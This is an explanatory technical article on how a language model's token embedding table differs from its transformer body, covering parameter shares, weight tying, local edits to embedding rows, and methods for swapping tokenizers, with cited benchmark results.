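# Separating a language model's token embeddings from its transformer body for targeted changes

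## What the token embeddings and the transformer body each do

A language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Most of a transformer's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are in two parts. The embedding table stores a vector for each token. The transformer body is a stack of layers that computes with those vectors, using the same parameters for every token.

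The difference matters when an engineer wants to add a missing word to a trained model, or correct a wrong fact, without changing anything else. Changing a token's vector in the input table has an effect only when that token appears in the text, so the engineer can tell in advance which inputs the change could affect. This is usually not possible for a change to the body, because its weights can affect every prediction the model makes.

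### One sentence through the model

For example, a model might be trained on text that mentions several times that Ada Brandt, an invented engineer, works for Siemens. If the model learned this, it should continue the prompt "Ada Brandt works for" with "Siemens".

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, here of 50,000 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer names are split into several. This prompt might become five tokens: "Ada", "Brand", "t", "works" and "for". The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary and passes the five numbers to the network.

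Each token's number selects one row of the embedding table. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes the table as a matrix with one row per token and as many columns as the model is wide, and notes that training adjusts it together with the rest of the network. If the width is 768, "Brand" becomes 768 numbers. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so "Brand" gets the same 768 numbers in "Ada Brandt" as in "Brand loyalty", and "bank" has one row for both rivers and money. Any distinction between these meanings has to come later, in the body.

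The network also needs information about the order of the tokens. Older models add a learned vector for each position. Newer ones often include this information in the attention step, as Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes for a family of open models.

The five vectors then enter the first of twelve transformer layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention, which moves information between positions, works like this:

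1. At each position the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value.
2. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and at all earlier ones.
3. It converts these products into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the values.
4. A fourth matrix transforms the sum, and the layer adds the result to the vector it started from.

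In the example, information about Ada Brandt can reach the position of "for" only through attention. The embedding row at that position belongs to a very common preposition and contains no information about her.

The feed-forward layer comes next and processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 with one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and returns the vector to 768 numbers with a second matrix. Again, the layer adds the result to the existing vector. It uses the same two matrices at all five positions, whatever the tokens.

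After twelve layers, the vector at "for" mostly describes what might follow. The output head, another matrix with one row per token, turns this vector into a prediction. Each token's score is the dot product of its output row with the final vector. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. If the model predicts well, "Siemens" gets one of the highest probabilities. The program that runs the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

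Some of the research on separating the embedding table from the transformer body used an older kind of transformer, whose best-known examples are BERT and RoBERTa. These models fill in hidden tokens in a text, so their attention covers the tokens on both sides. The parts are otherwise the same.

### How many parameters sit on each side

The table is easy to count. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 it holds 50,000 × 768 = 38.4 million parameters.

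In each layer of the transformer body, attention has four matrices of 768 × 768, about 2.4 million parameters, and the feed-forward layer has two of 768 × 3,072, about 4.7 million. The total is 12 × 768², or 7.1 million. *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure for a layer of this width. Twelve layers have about 85 million parameters, leaving out a few small vectors that have little effect on the total. The embedding table is then 31% of the model's 123 million parameters.

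That total is for a model with weight tying, which uses one matrix as both the input table and the output head. A separate output head would add another 38.4 million parameters.

Qwen3.5 9B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen group, has a published width of 4,096 and 248,320 token rows. Its input table therefore holds 248,320 × 4,096 parameters, or about 1.02 billion. This is 26 times as many as in the small example's table, but only about 11% of the model's nominal 9 billion parameters.

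A short formula explains the drop. If V is the number of tokens, d the width and L the number of layers, the table has V × d parameters and the body roughly 12 × L × d². Divide both by d, and the table's share with tied weights is

V / (V + 12 × L × d).

The share rises with vocabulary size and falls as the body gets wider or deeper. The formula is rough because the proportions of the layers differ in recent models. It predicts a share of 14% for Qwen3.5 9B.

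Published parameter counts show both effects. In the table below, the figures for BERT and XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages, come from Chung and colleagues. The Gemma 4 figures come from Google DeepMind and leave out image encoders and other add-ons. Meta's documentation lists a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and tied embeddings for Gemma 4, so its embedding table counts only once.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Parameters in the table | Total parameters | Table's share |
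|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer example | 50,000 | 38.4 million | 123 million | 31% |
| BERT Base | 30,000 | 23 million | 110 million | 21% |
| BERT Large | 30,000 | 31 million | 335 million | 9% |
| XLM-R Base | 250,000 | 192 million | 270 million | 71% |
| XLM-R Large | 250,000 | 256 million | 550 million | 47% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 248,320 | 1.02 billion | 9 billion | 11% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 262,144 | 1.0 billion | 11.9 billion | 8% |
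| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 1.41 billion | 30.7 billion | 5% |

XLM-R Base and Gemma 4 31B have vocabularies of nearly the same size, but the embedding table makes up most of XLM-R Base and only a twentieth of Gemma 4 31B. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) calculates that cutting a vocabulary from 256,000 tokens to 24,000 removes 90.6% of the embedding parameters at any width, but that this saves a smaller share of the whole model as the body grows.

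The embedding table keeps growing in absolute terms. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes a hypothetical model with 250,000 tokens and a width of 24,576, whose table would need 6.14 billion parameters, a real burden on memory. By the 12 × d² rule, however, a single layer of that model's body would hold about 7.2 billion parameters, more than the whole table.

Gemma 4 31B's embedding table holds 1.41 billion numbers, but the model looks up only one row of about 5,400 for each input token, so the table's storage size is also a poor guide to how much of it the model uses at once. The model then passes the resulting vector through a body of 29.3 billion parameters.

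The two smallest Gemma 4 models are exceptions. They have additional lookup tables of learned vectors. The input tokens alone determine which vectors are looked up, and the model feeds these into every layer. In the smaller of the two, E2B, Google DeepMind counts 400 million parameters in the ordinary table, 2.34 billion in the additional ones and 1.87 billion in the body. Lookup tables make up about 59% of its text parameters.

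### The hypothesis behind the split

By design, an embedding row depends only on the identity of its token, and all tokens go through the same transformer body. What information each part learns in training has to be found by experiment. Researchers have worked with the hypothesis that the embedding table holds the meanings of particular words, while the body holds general processing that would work just as well on other words.

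The idea that the embeddings and the body do different jobs goes back to Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*. They trained a model on English, froze the body, and learned new token embeddings for a second language. The results were close to those of models trained on several languages at once, and they concluded that a model trained on one language learns some abstractions that carry over to others. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) were more explicit about the separate jobs in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*. They described the method's "underlying assumption" as being that the embedding layer handles "language-specific lexical meanings" and the body handles "high-level general reasoning".

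This division of roles between the embedding table and the transformer body is an assumption, since nothing in ordinary training enforces it. The same prediction error adjusts both together, so information about a word can end up wherever it reduces that error.

There is some direct evidence that input rows carry a fair amount of word meaning. Chung and colleagues took pairs of words that people had rated for relatedness and checked whether the dot products of the words' embeddings followed the ratings. On MEN, one such collection of word pairs, a model with separate input and output matrices had a correlation of 39.2 (out of 100) for its input rows and 27.7 for its output rows. The input correlation is moderate, and the test can't show that this information about meaning is absent from the body.

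Other findings count against a clean division between embeddings and body. Artetxe and colleagues found that when bodies trained on other languages were transferred to English, knowledge of word meaning survived better than knowledge of syntax. A fully general body would not show this gap. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) reports that freezing the body of XLM-R, a multilingual model, and retraining randomly initialised embeddings gave much worse results than leaving the model alone. It attributes this to XLM-R keeping different languages, or at least different scripts, in different regions of the embedding space, so new embeddings that start at random don't line up with the regions the frozen body can use.

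Chen's related diagnosis, in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, the thesis chapter based on the 2023 paper, is that embeddings can take on too much structure from their training language, and the rest of the network then becomes rigid around it. If this is right, the embedding table and the body depend on each other's details, and the boundary between them depends partly on how the model was trained.

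Another limit is that a name like "Ada Brandt" has no row of its own in the table. It is split into "Ada", "Brand" and "t", each of which also appears in thousands of unrelated sentences, and only the body can combine the three into a person with an employer. The strong form of the hypothesis, that the table holds everything specific and the body everything general, therefore can't be true of an ordinary model. A weaker form, that new rows can change which words a body works with while the body stays the same, is more plausible and may be enough for practical purposes. It still needs testing on each kind of model, because the experiments by Artetxe and by Chen used 12-layer fill-in-the-blank models, which are very different from a current model with 30 billion parameters.

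### What a targeted change has to achieve

A targeted intervention changes selected parameters to try to alter one behaviour of a model without affecting the others. Suppose Ada Brandt moves from Siemens to Bosch. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triplets, such as (Ada Brandt, employer, Siemens), so an editor can record the move by replacing one entry. Chen and colleagues point out that language models are harder to edit, since updating the weights to change one fact may disrupt several others.

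Three measures describe how well such an edit has worked. Researchers usually compute each over many edits and report percentages.

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer on the prompt used for the edit. If the engineer made the change with "Ada Brandt works for", the model should continue with "Bosch". A strict test requires "Bosch" to be the most probable continuation, while a lenient one only requires it to be more probable than "Siemens", so an edit can pass the lenient test and fail the strict one.

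Generalisation is how often the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded. The model should complete both "Ada Brandt's employer is" and "The company that pays Ada Brandt's salary is" with "Bosch". An edit with high efficacy and low generalisation has changed how the model completes one particular wording but left the old fact in place elsewhere.

Specificity is how well an edit preserves the model's answers to unrelated questions. The natural baseline is the model's own answers before the edit, right or wrong, because the edit was not supposed to change them. A question about the capital of Portugal is an easy test. Questions close to the edited fact are harder. For example, the model should still answer that Jonas Weber, an invented colleague, works for Siemens and that Siemens has its headquarters in Munich.

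No single measure is enough. A model that answers "Bosch" to every question about a person's employer would score perfectly on efficacy and generalisation, and would fail only the question about Jonas Weber.

The choice between editing the embedding table and editing the transformer body affects specificity most directly. In a model with a separate output head, replacing the vector for "Brand" leaves the model's outputs exactly the same on texts without that token, but it affects every text that contains it, including those about brand loyalty.

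## Choosing where to cut: input rows, output rows and shared weights

Changing the input vector for "Brand" doesn't affect the model's output on texts without that token, because the model uses the input table only to look up the vectors of the tokens in the text. For a prompt with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the body f turns the rows E[x₁] to E[xₙ] of the input table E into a final vector, h = f(E[x₁], …, E[xₙ]). The output head U then gives each token t in the vocabulary the score U[t] · h.

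If an engineer changes only the input row of one token, r, and r isn't in the prompt, the lookup returns the same rows as before. The body then produces the same hidden state h, and because the output matrix U hasn't changed, every score and probability stays the same. This locality property holds for a change of any size, whatever the body has learned.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) taught a model new words by learning embeddings for them and leaving the existing weights intact. A prompt without any of the new words therefore gets the same output as before.

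### What locality doesn't cover

The prompt here means all of the network's input. In a chat, that includes the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and the special tokens that mark where each turn begins, so changing the embedding row for a turn marker affects every conversation. Changing the row for "the" affects nearly every English text.

A row also represents a string of characters, which may not match what the engineer wants to change. Many tokenizers have one token for "Rome" at the start of a text and another for "Rome" after a space, so changing only the first token's row misses most mentions of the city. A change meant for Ada Brandt also affects other texts that contain the tokens in her name, unless the model has another table with rows for n-grams (runs of several tokens).

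When generating text, a model reads each token it has just written, so it may write "Rome" itself and then look up the changed row. The edit has no effect until then. The probability of any continuation without "Rome" is a product of unchanged probabilities, so the edit can't alter how likely the model is to write "Rome" at all, only what it writes afterwards.

This limits what changing an input row can do. If the prompt is "The capital of Italy is", no change to the input row of "Rome" can alter the chance that the next token is "Rome". Likewise, a new input row for "Bosch" can't make the model complete "Ada Brandt works for" with "Bosch". A new output row can, but it would probably also make "Bosch" more likely after "Jonas Weber works for", because the output head scores every token on every prompt and the final vectors for two prompts about employers tend to be similar.

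### How weight tying breaks locality

With weight tying, E and U are the same matrix, so changing the input row for "Rome" also changes the model's score for "Rome" as the next token on every prompt.

In this example, a model uses vectors of two numbers, and its prompt, "The capital of France is", doesn't mention Rome. The final vector is (1, 0.5), and there are three candidates for the next token. An engineer changes the row for "Rome" from (0, 1) to (2, 1).

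| Token | Original row | Original score | Original probability | After the change, separate matrices | After the change, tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Lyon | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

With tied weights, the score of "Rome" rises to 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the model now gives the wrong capital. The change affects only the input row if the matrices are separate, and this prompt doesn't use that row.

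If the engineer adds a vector δ to the row of r, the score of r on a prompt without r changes by δ · h, and all other scores stay the same. The damage is a change in the odds of r against all other tokens by a factor of e^(δ·h). Here δ is (2, 0), so δ · h is 2 and the odds rise by a factor of 7.4.

If "Rome" had a one-in-a-million chance, the same factor raises it to about seven in a million, which nobody would notice. The side effects are therefore worst on prompts where the token was already a plausible continuation. But a very large change is dangerous on any prompt. If δ · h were 20, a token with a one-in-a-million chance would become almost certain.

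In a trained model, an engineer can easily avoid this problem by storing the new vector for "Rome" separately, using it only at the input, and leaving the shared row in place for scoring. This adds one row and restores locality exactly. Copying the whole shared matrix and editing the input copy has the same effect, but it would add 636 million parameters to Qwen3.5 4B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a width of 2,560. The smallest Gemma 4 models also have per-layer tables, which Raschka describes in *per layer embeddings*. These tables are not used for scoring, so changes to their rows stay local even though the main table is tied.

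New tokens need some care even when the input and output matrices are separate. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) points out that a model needs an output row for a new token if it is to write it, and that with tied weights this row is the same as the input row. The new output row lowers the probabilities of the old tokens on every prompt. If the new token gets probability p, the probability of each old token is multiplied by 1 − p. Blocking the new token from the output removes this effect.

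*Rethinking Weight Tying*, by Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), proposes a stricter link between the input and output matrices. The method computes both from one shared store of token vectors, so changing a token's entry in that store again affects both.

### Input and output rows are different vectors

*Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that a token's input and output rows are largely perpendicular in several models with separate matrices, so tying them may hurt the model. An engineer who adds a token to a model with separate matrices also can't expect a good input row to work as an output row.

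In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shared row is more like an input row or an output row. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices and measured the cosine similarity of matching rows, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The tied matrix had a similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 to its input matrix.

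They also trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and tracked the gradients, which are used to adjust each parameter during training. During the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix came from its output role. When they multiplied the input gradients by five, the matrix became slightly more like an input matrix and less like an output matrix, which supports their explanation.

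The two public versions of OLMo-1B were trained on different data, with one run of each, so the exact similarities are weak evidence. GPT-Neo and Pythia, two other model families, gave the same ordering. For editing, the result means that a row in a tied model is mainly a vector for predicting the token. Changing the row to alter how the model processes the token as input interferes with predicting that token, which influenced the row most during training.

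### What separate matrices cost

Using separate input and output matrices makes a model larger. According to Lopardo's figures, tying Pythia's separate matrices would remove 37% of the parameters from the 70-million-parameter model but under 5% from the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

The effect on quality is less clear. Weight tying became popular after 2017, when it improved recurrent networks, an older design. In 2020, Chung and colleagues tested it on a 12-layer multilingual model trained to fill in blanks. Separating the input and output matrices raised the parameter count during training from 177 million to 269 million. However, the average score on XTREME, a set of tasks in many languages, rose only from 62.3 to 62.7, and scores on some tasks fell slightly.

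They found a larger gain from giving the two matrices different widths. With input vectors of 128 numbers, widening the output vectors from 128 to 3,072 raised the average from 56.6 to 61.8. Using the parameters saved on the input side to deepen the body to 23 layers raised the average to 66.2, with about as many parameters in the final model as in the original. These models discard the output matrix before they are used on a task, so widening it doesn't make the final model larger, but a model that writes text has to keep it.

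More recent experiments with text-generating models find little benefit in simply separating the input and output matrices, at least for small models. Batley and Saha (2026), in *Leviathan*, trained a tied model with 407 million parameters and a version with separate matrices and 611 million, both on 8.4 billion tokens. They measured loss as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, in units called nats. The larger model ended with a higher loss, 2.801 nats against 2.784. But the gap had shrunk from 0.178 nats early in training to 0.017 at the end, so a longer run might have closed it.

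Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Onóna*. Separate matrices were worse by 0.009 nats in a model with 142 million parameters and by 0.003 in one with 330 million. At the smaller size, two tied runs with different random seeds differed by 0.008 nats, so this is hardly evidence of a difference.

*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reports that separate matrices mainly speed up training and don't improve the final model if there is enough data. That fits the small final differences but contradicts the slow start that Batley and Saha saw. Lopardo and colleagues recommend separate matrices whenever the parameter budget allows. They argue that tied models' early layers work with unsuitable vectors, but concede that later layers may make up for this.

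For an engineer who wants local edits, separate matrices therefore probably use more memory but reduce quality very little. None of these training comparisons covers a model with tens of billions of parameters.

### Which open models tie their weights

Recent small open models usually tie the output layer to the token embeddings, while large ones usually keep separate matrices. Qwen lists the two as tied in Qwen3.5 4B, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* indicates that they are separate in the larger Qwen3.5 27B. In the previous generation, Qwen3, the change from tied to separate matrices came between the 4B and 8B models, according to Lopardo and colleagues, who also list OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as having separate matrices.

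Meta's Llama models follow the same pattern. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) notes that Llama 3.2 ties its input and output embeddings at 1B and 3B, while Llama 3.1 8B does not. Google's Gemma family ties them at every size that paper covers, and Gemma 4 31B still does. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model ties its embeddings, and it is safer to check "tie_word_embeddings" in the model's configuration file before editing a row.

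### When a function replaces the input table

Batley and Saha took the weak result for plain separation as a reason to redesign the input side. Their model, Leviathan, keeps a full output head but replaces the input table with a learned function of the token's number in the vocabulary. It works as follows:

1. It writes the token's number with three digits in base 59. This gives 59³ = 205,379 combinations, enough for a vocabulary of 200,376 tokens.
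2. Each digit selects a vector from its own codebook, a small table of 59 learned vectors. The function adds the three vectors together.
3. Eight parallel units each transform the sum with learned curves.
4. The function adds their outputs to get the token's embedding.

At a width of 2,048, the function has 2.25 million parameters, while an ordinary embedding table would have 410 million. A 1.2-billion-parameter model using the function reached a loss of 2.402 nats, compared with 2.489 for a tied model of nearly the same size. Most of the gain was on rare tokens, which get few updates in an ordinary table but share parameters with other tokens in the function. Batley and Saha used one random seed for each configuration and tested no models larger than 1.2 billion parameters.

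Sharing parameters between tokens helps rare tokens but makes it harder to edit a single token, because no parameter belongs to "Rome" alone. Changing one codebook vector alters every token with the same digit in the same place, which can be up to 3,481 tokens. Changing all three of the vectors for "Rome" affects about 5% of the possible numbers, and the other tokens affected are related to "Rome" only by shared digits. A change to the learned curves can alter every embedding in the vocabulary.

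The problem disappears once training is over. The function depends only on the token's number, so a program can compute all the embeddings once and store them as an ordinary table, which took Batley and Saha 77 milliseconds. An engineer can then overwrite the row for "Rome" in the stored table, and because the output head is separate, the locality argument applies in full. However, the full table takes up memory, and the engineer has to repeat the edit whenever someone recomputes the table after further training.

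The same approach should work for the input method in *Kronecker Embeddings*, which builds each token's vector from its bytes. That method can't use ordinary weight tying, because its vectors generally differ in width from the body's.

### Which matrix to change

| Purpose | With separate matrices | With tied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change how the model reads an existing token | Its input row | A separate copy of its row, used only at the input |
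| Make the model write an existing token more or less often | Its output row, which affects every prompt | A separate copy of its row, used only for scoring; this also affects every prompt |
| Add a token that the model only reads | A new input row | A new shared row, with the token blocked from the output |
| Add a token that the model also writes | A new input row and a new output row | A new shared row |
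| Switch to a new tokenizer | Both matrices | The shared matrix |
| Change a fact about a name with several tokens | The body, or an n-gram table if the model has one | The body, or an n-gram table if the model has one |

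## Replacing the whole embedding layer for a new language or tokenizer

Moving a model to a new tokenizer may require tens of thousands of new embedding rows, and moving it to a new language may require a whole new table. Confining the change to embedding rows does little to limit its effects, because almost every prompt then contains changed rows. Only the transformer body stays fixed, so the result depends on how well it works with vectors it wasn't trained on.

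Developers usually replace the embedding layer to reduce computation. A tokenizer built mainly from English text splits other languages into many short pieces, so a model that generates one token at a time needs more steps to produce the same sentence. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, built a larger tokenizer for a model from their company, Liquid AI. The new tokenizer encodes Thai text in a quarter as many tokens as the old one.

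### Relearning the table from scratch

Artetxe and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2019. It moves an English model to a second language for which the engineer has plain text but no labelled examples of the task:

1. Pretrain a model on English text by having it fill in hidden tokens.
2. Freeze the body. Give the second language its own tokenizer and a new, random embedding table, and train only this table on text in that language.
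3. Go back to the English table and freeze it. Train the body on labelled English examples of the task.
4. Assemble the final model from the tuned body and the second language's table.

In step 2 the prediction error passes back through the frozen body, so training pushes each new row towards a vector that this body can already use. Steps 2 and 3 don't depend on each other, so an engineer with ten languages and five tasks can train ten tables and five bodies and combine them into 50 models.

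The main test was XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With new token embeddings alone, accuracy averaged 67.8% over 15 languages. Models that learned English and the other language together from the start, with vocabularies of the same size, averaged 71.1%. Adding separate position vectors for each language, and random noise on the embeddings in step 3, raised the 67.8% to 70.0%. Artetxe and colleagues generally trained each model only once, so a difference of one point may be due to chance.

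The procedure did worse on XQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. With only new token embeddings, it scored 61.1 on F1, which measures the overlap between the given and correct answers on a scale up to 100, compared with 67.0 for the jointly trained models. Adding adapters, which are small trainable layers, to the frozen body in step 2 raised the score to 66.8. Even in these 12-layer models, a new embedding table was nearly enough for classifying sentence pairs, but finding an answer in a text required some change to the body.

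### How much text the new table needs

Chen and colleagues measured this using only English, to exclude the effect of differences between languages. They took a 12-layer model trained on English, discarded its embedding table, and relearned the table on English samples of 1,000 to 10 billion tokens while keeping the body frozen. They then joined each relearned table to a body tuned for XNLI and tested the result in English.

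With plenty of text, accuracy was close to 80%, but it dropped steeply below 10 million tokens, to about 35% for the smallest samples. Guessing among three answers gives 33%, so these models had essentially lost the ability, even though their transformer bodies were undamaged.

Part of the drop occurs because many tokens are rare in the sample. A sample of 10 million tokens contains each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary 200 times on average, but token frequencies are so uneven that many tokens appear only a few times or not at all. Their input rows stay close to their random initial values.

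English was also the easiest case because the body already suited English. A distant language would probably need more text. Chen's remedy was to reset the embeddings repeatedly during pretraining, which can't be done for a model that is already pretrained. For such a model, the engineer can look for better initial embeddings than random ones.

### Building new rows from old ones

*BuzzASR* (2026), on speech recognition models for single languages, shows how much the initialization of new embedding rows can matter. The team replaced the tokenizer for 17 languages, with three training runs for each method. The median character error rate after training was 7.4 when each new row started as an old row or a sum of old rows, and 15.1 when the new rows started with random values.

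The simplest methods use the old tokenizer to split each new token. If it splits the new token "Siemens" into "Sie" and "mens", the new embedding row can start as the average of the rows for those two pieces. This relies on spelling, and the pieces may have little to do with the word's meaning.

Two better-known methods, WECHSEL and FOCUS, choose the old rows by meaning. Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, describe how they work:

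- WECHSEL uses a second set of vectors that covers both vocabularies, so that Spanish "perro" lies near English "dog". The new row is a weighted average of old rows, with higher weights for tokens that are closer in this second set.
- FOCUS copies the rows of all tokens that appear in both vocabularies. It then builds every other row as a weighted combination of the copied ones. The weights again come from a second set of vectors, which only has to cover the new vocabulary.

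Both methods normally provide a starting point for further training. Minixhofer and colleagues wanted an embedding table that works immediately with any tokenizer, so they trained a second transformer to predict one. The old tokenizer first splits each new token into tokens from the old vocabulary. The second transformer reads the old embedding rows for these tokens and returns an input row and an output row for the new token.

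This network trains with a different tokenizer at every step. A program builds each tokenizer from frequent strings of characters in a pool of texts, adding noise to their frequencies so that the tokenizers vary. The network predicts an embedding table for that tokenizer, and the language model uses the table to process a batch of text. Training then updates the network to reduce the language model's prediction error, leaving the language model unchanged. A penalty keeps the predicted rows of old tokens close to the originals.

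They tested this on the multilingual model XLM-R, with a new tokenizer for each of 13 languages. Average accuracy on XNLI was 72.6% with the original tokenizer and 71.2% with the predicted tables. FOCUS reached 68.6% and the plain average of pieces 68.4%, so the more elaborate choice of old rows gained almost nothing here. They also switched the text-generating model Mistral 7B to a tokenizer that needs about 10% fewer tokens for code, and the correctness of its generated code stayed within about 3% of the original.

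Training the second network takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once for each language model. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) improves the network by training it to make the model with the new table imitate the original model, rather than predict text well. This raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 67.5% to 74.0% immediately after one switch to a new table.

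### Transplanting a tokenizer without training

Often the new tokenizer comes from another model, the donor, which has a trained row for every token in it. Those rows don't fit the first model, because the two models learned different coordinates and may differ in width. Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, get around this with the tokens that both vocabularies share. They copy the first model's own rows for these. For each missing token, they work out a mixture of shared tokens in the donor and use the same mixture in the first model:

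1. Take the donor's vector v for the missing token. At the start, the remainder r is equal to v.
2. Find the shared token whose donor vector has the largest dot product with r, ignoring the sign, and add it to a list.
3. Calculate the weights that bring the weighted sum of all the donor vectors on the list as close as possible to v.
4. Subtract this sum from v to get a new r. Repeat from step 2 until the list has k tokens. Goddard and Neto recommend 64.
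5. Multiply the first model's rows for the listed tokens by the same weights and add them up.

If D is the donor's table, E the first model's table and α the weights, then v ≈ Σ αⱼD[j], and the new row is Σ αⱼE[j].

This makes sense if a single rotation U turns D[j] into approximately E[j] for every shared token. Rotations preserve weighted sums, so Uv ≈ Σ αⱼU D[j] ≈ Σ αⱼE[j], and the new row is about where the first model would have put the missing token. Goddard and Neto don't prove that such a rotation always exists.

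Their example mixtures of eight tokens each are partly sensible. The mixture for the Portuguese "várias" (several) consists largely of "varias", "varios", "diversas" and "various". The one for the Chinese word for "expert" includes "experts", "expert" and "Scientists". But the mixture for a Chinese word meaning "profit-making" includes ".Windows" as well as "lucrative".

With 32 tokens per mixture, building about 41,000 rows took 74 seconds on one H100 processor. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers before and after three transplants, with no further training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last two columns show results for crude alternatives that copy the shared rows and give every missing token the same vector, either the average of the old embedding table or zero.

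| Model and new tokenizer | Test | Original | Matching pursuit | Average vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B, from Llama 3 | MMLU | 64.5 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, from Llama 3 | GSM8K | 55.9 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 1B, from Qwen 2.5 | MMLU | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 1B, from Qwen 2.5 | GSM8K | 6.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, from Mistral NeMo | MMLU | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
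| Qwen 2.5 7B, from Mistral NeMo | GSM8K | 82.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.8 |

Filling the new rows with zeros gives MMLU scores almost as good as matching pursuit's, and equally good in the Llama model. Copying the shared rows seems to account for most of the performance, because English test questions consist mainly of tokens that both vocabularies contain. On XNLI, which also covers other languages and is a harder test of the new rows, matching pursuit lowered Mistral NeMo's accuracy from 43.7% to 37.8%, a loss of more than half of the model's lead over guessing.

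FOCUS did very badly in the same comparison, scoring 23.0% on MMLU with Mistral NeMo, even though it also copies the shared rows. Goddard and Neto suspect that badly placed new rows interfere with the copied ones. This could happen through the output head, where every new row takes some probability from the old tokens.

Further training reduces these differences. After two billion more tokens, the Llama models that started from FOCUS and from matching pursuit had the same prediction error on Wikipedia text, 0.673 bits per byte, compared with 0.661 for the original model. On MMLU, the matching pursuit model still scored higher, with 37.3% compared with 34.4% for the FOCUS model.

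*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), by a separate team, used the method to give three Qwen3 models a Portuguese tokenizer. Cutting the vocabulary from 151,000 to 49,000 tokens removed about 68% of the embedding parameters. Right after the transplant, the models kept much of their performance on a harder set of benchmarks but did worse on an easier set that depends more on predicting ordinary text.

### Why arithmetic fails

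Two of the three transplants ruined the model's arithmetic. Goddard and Neto attribute this to how tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "1234" into "123" and "4", and has 1,110 number tokens. Mistral NeMo and Qwen 2.5 give each digit its own token, so they have only ten number tokens.

When Mistral NeMo gets the Llama tokenizer, the method has to build an embedding row for "123" from other tokens, some of which may not be numbers. In addition, the transformer body learned to calculate with one digit at a time. After transplants between tokenizers that split numbers differently, models often gave single-digit answers to problems with multi-digit answers.

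The transplant from Qwen to Llama is more informative, even though the small Llama model originally solved few problems. Llama's vocabulary already includes the ten single digits, so their rows could be copied exactly. The score still fell from 6.8% to 1.4%, whichever method supplied the other rows, probably because the body had learned arithmetic on groups of three digits, which a new embedding table can't change.

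As a check, Goddard and Neto gave Qwen 2.5 7B the Mistral NeMo tokenizer, which splits numbers the same way as Qwen's original tokenizer. The GSM8K score fell by 5.6% of its original value, compared with 74% for Mistral NeMo with the Llama tokenizer. This supports their explanation, although Qwen was a different and stronger model. Engineers designing a new tokenizer can avoid the problem by keeping the old rule for numbers.

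### When fifty rows are enough

Two models can share a vocabulary but have different embedding rows. One example is a base model, trained only to continue text, and the instruct model made by training it to follow instructions.

*DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi et al., 2026) teaches an instruct model the contents of new documents by training the base model on them. It then adds the resulting change in the base model's body, multiplied by a factor of at most 1, to the instruct model's body. The aim is to add knowledge without weakening the model's ability to follow instructions. Because the change has to work with the instruct model's embeddings, *DKL* replaces the base model's embedding table with the instruct model's before training.

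To test which rows matter, they also ranked Mistral 7B's tokens by the distance between their base and instruct rows, and swapped only the rows of the 50 tokens that differed most. The test had 313 questions about an IBM technical manual, and the figures are the percentages of answers that another language model judged correct.

| Rows taken from the instruct model | Question alone | Question with retrieved passages |
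|---|---|---|
| All | 73.8 | 86.6 |
| The 50 most changed | 74.1 | 87.2 |
| All except those 50 | 72.5 | 83.4 |
| None | 72.8 | 84.6 |

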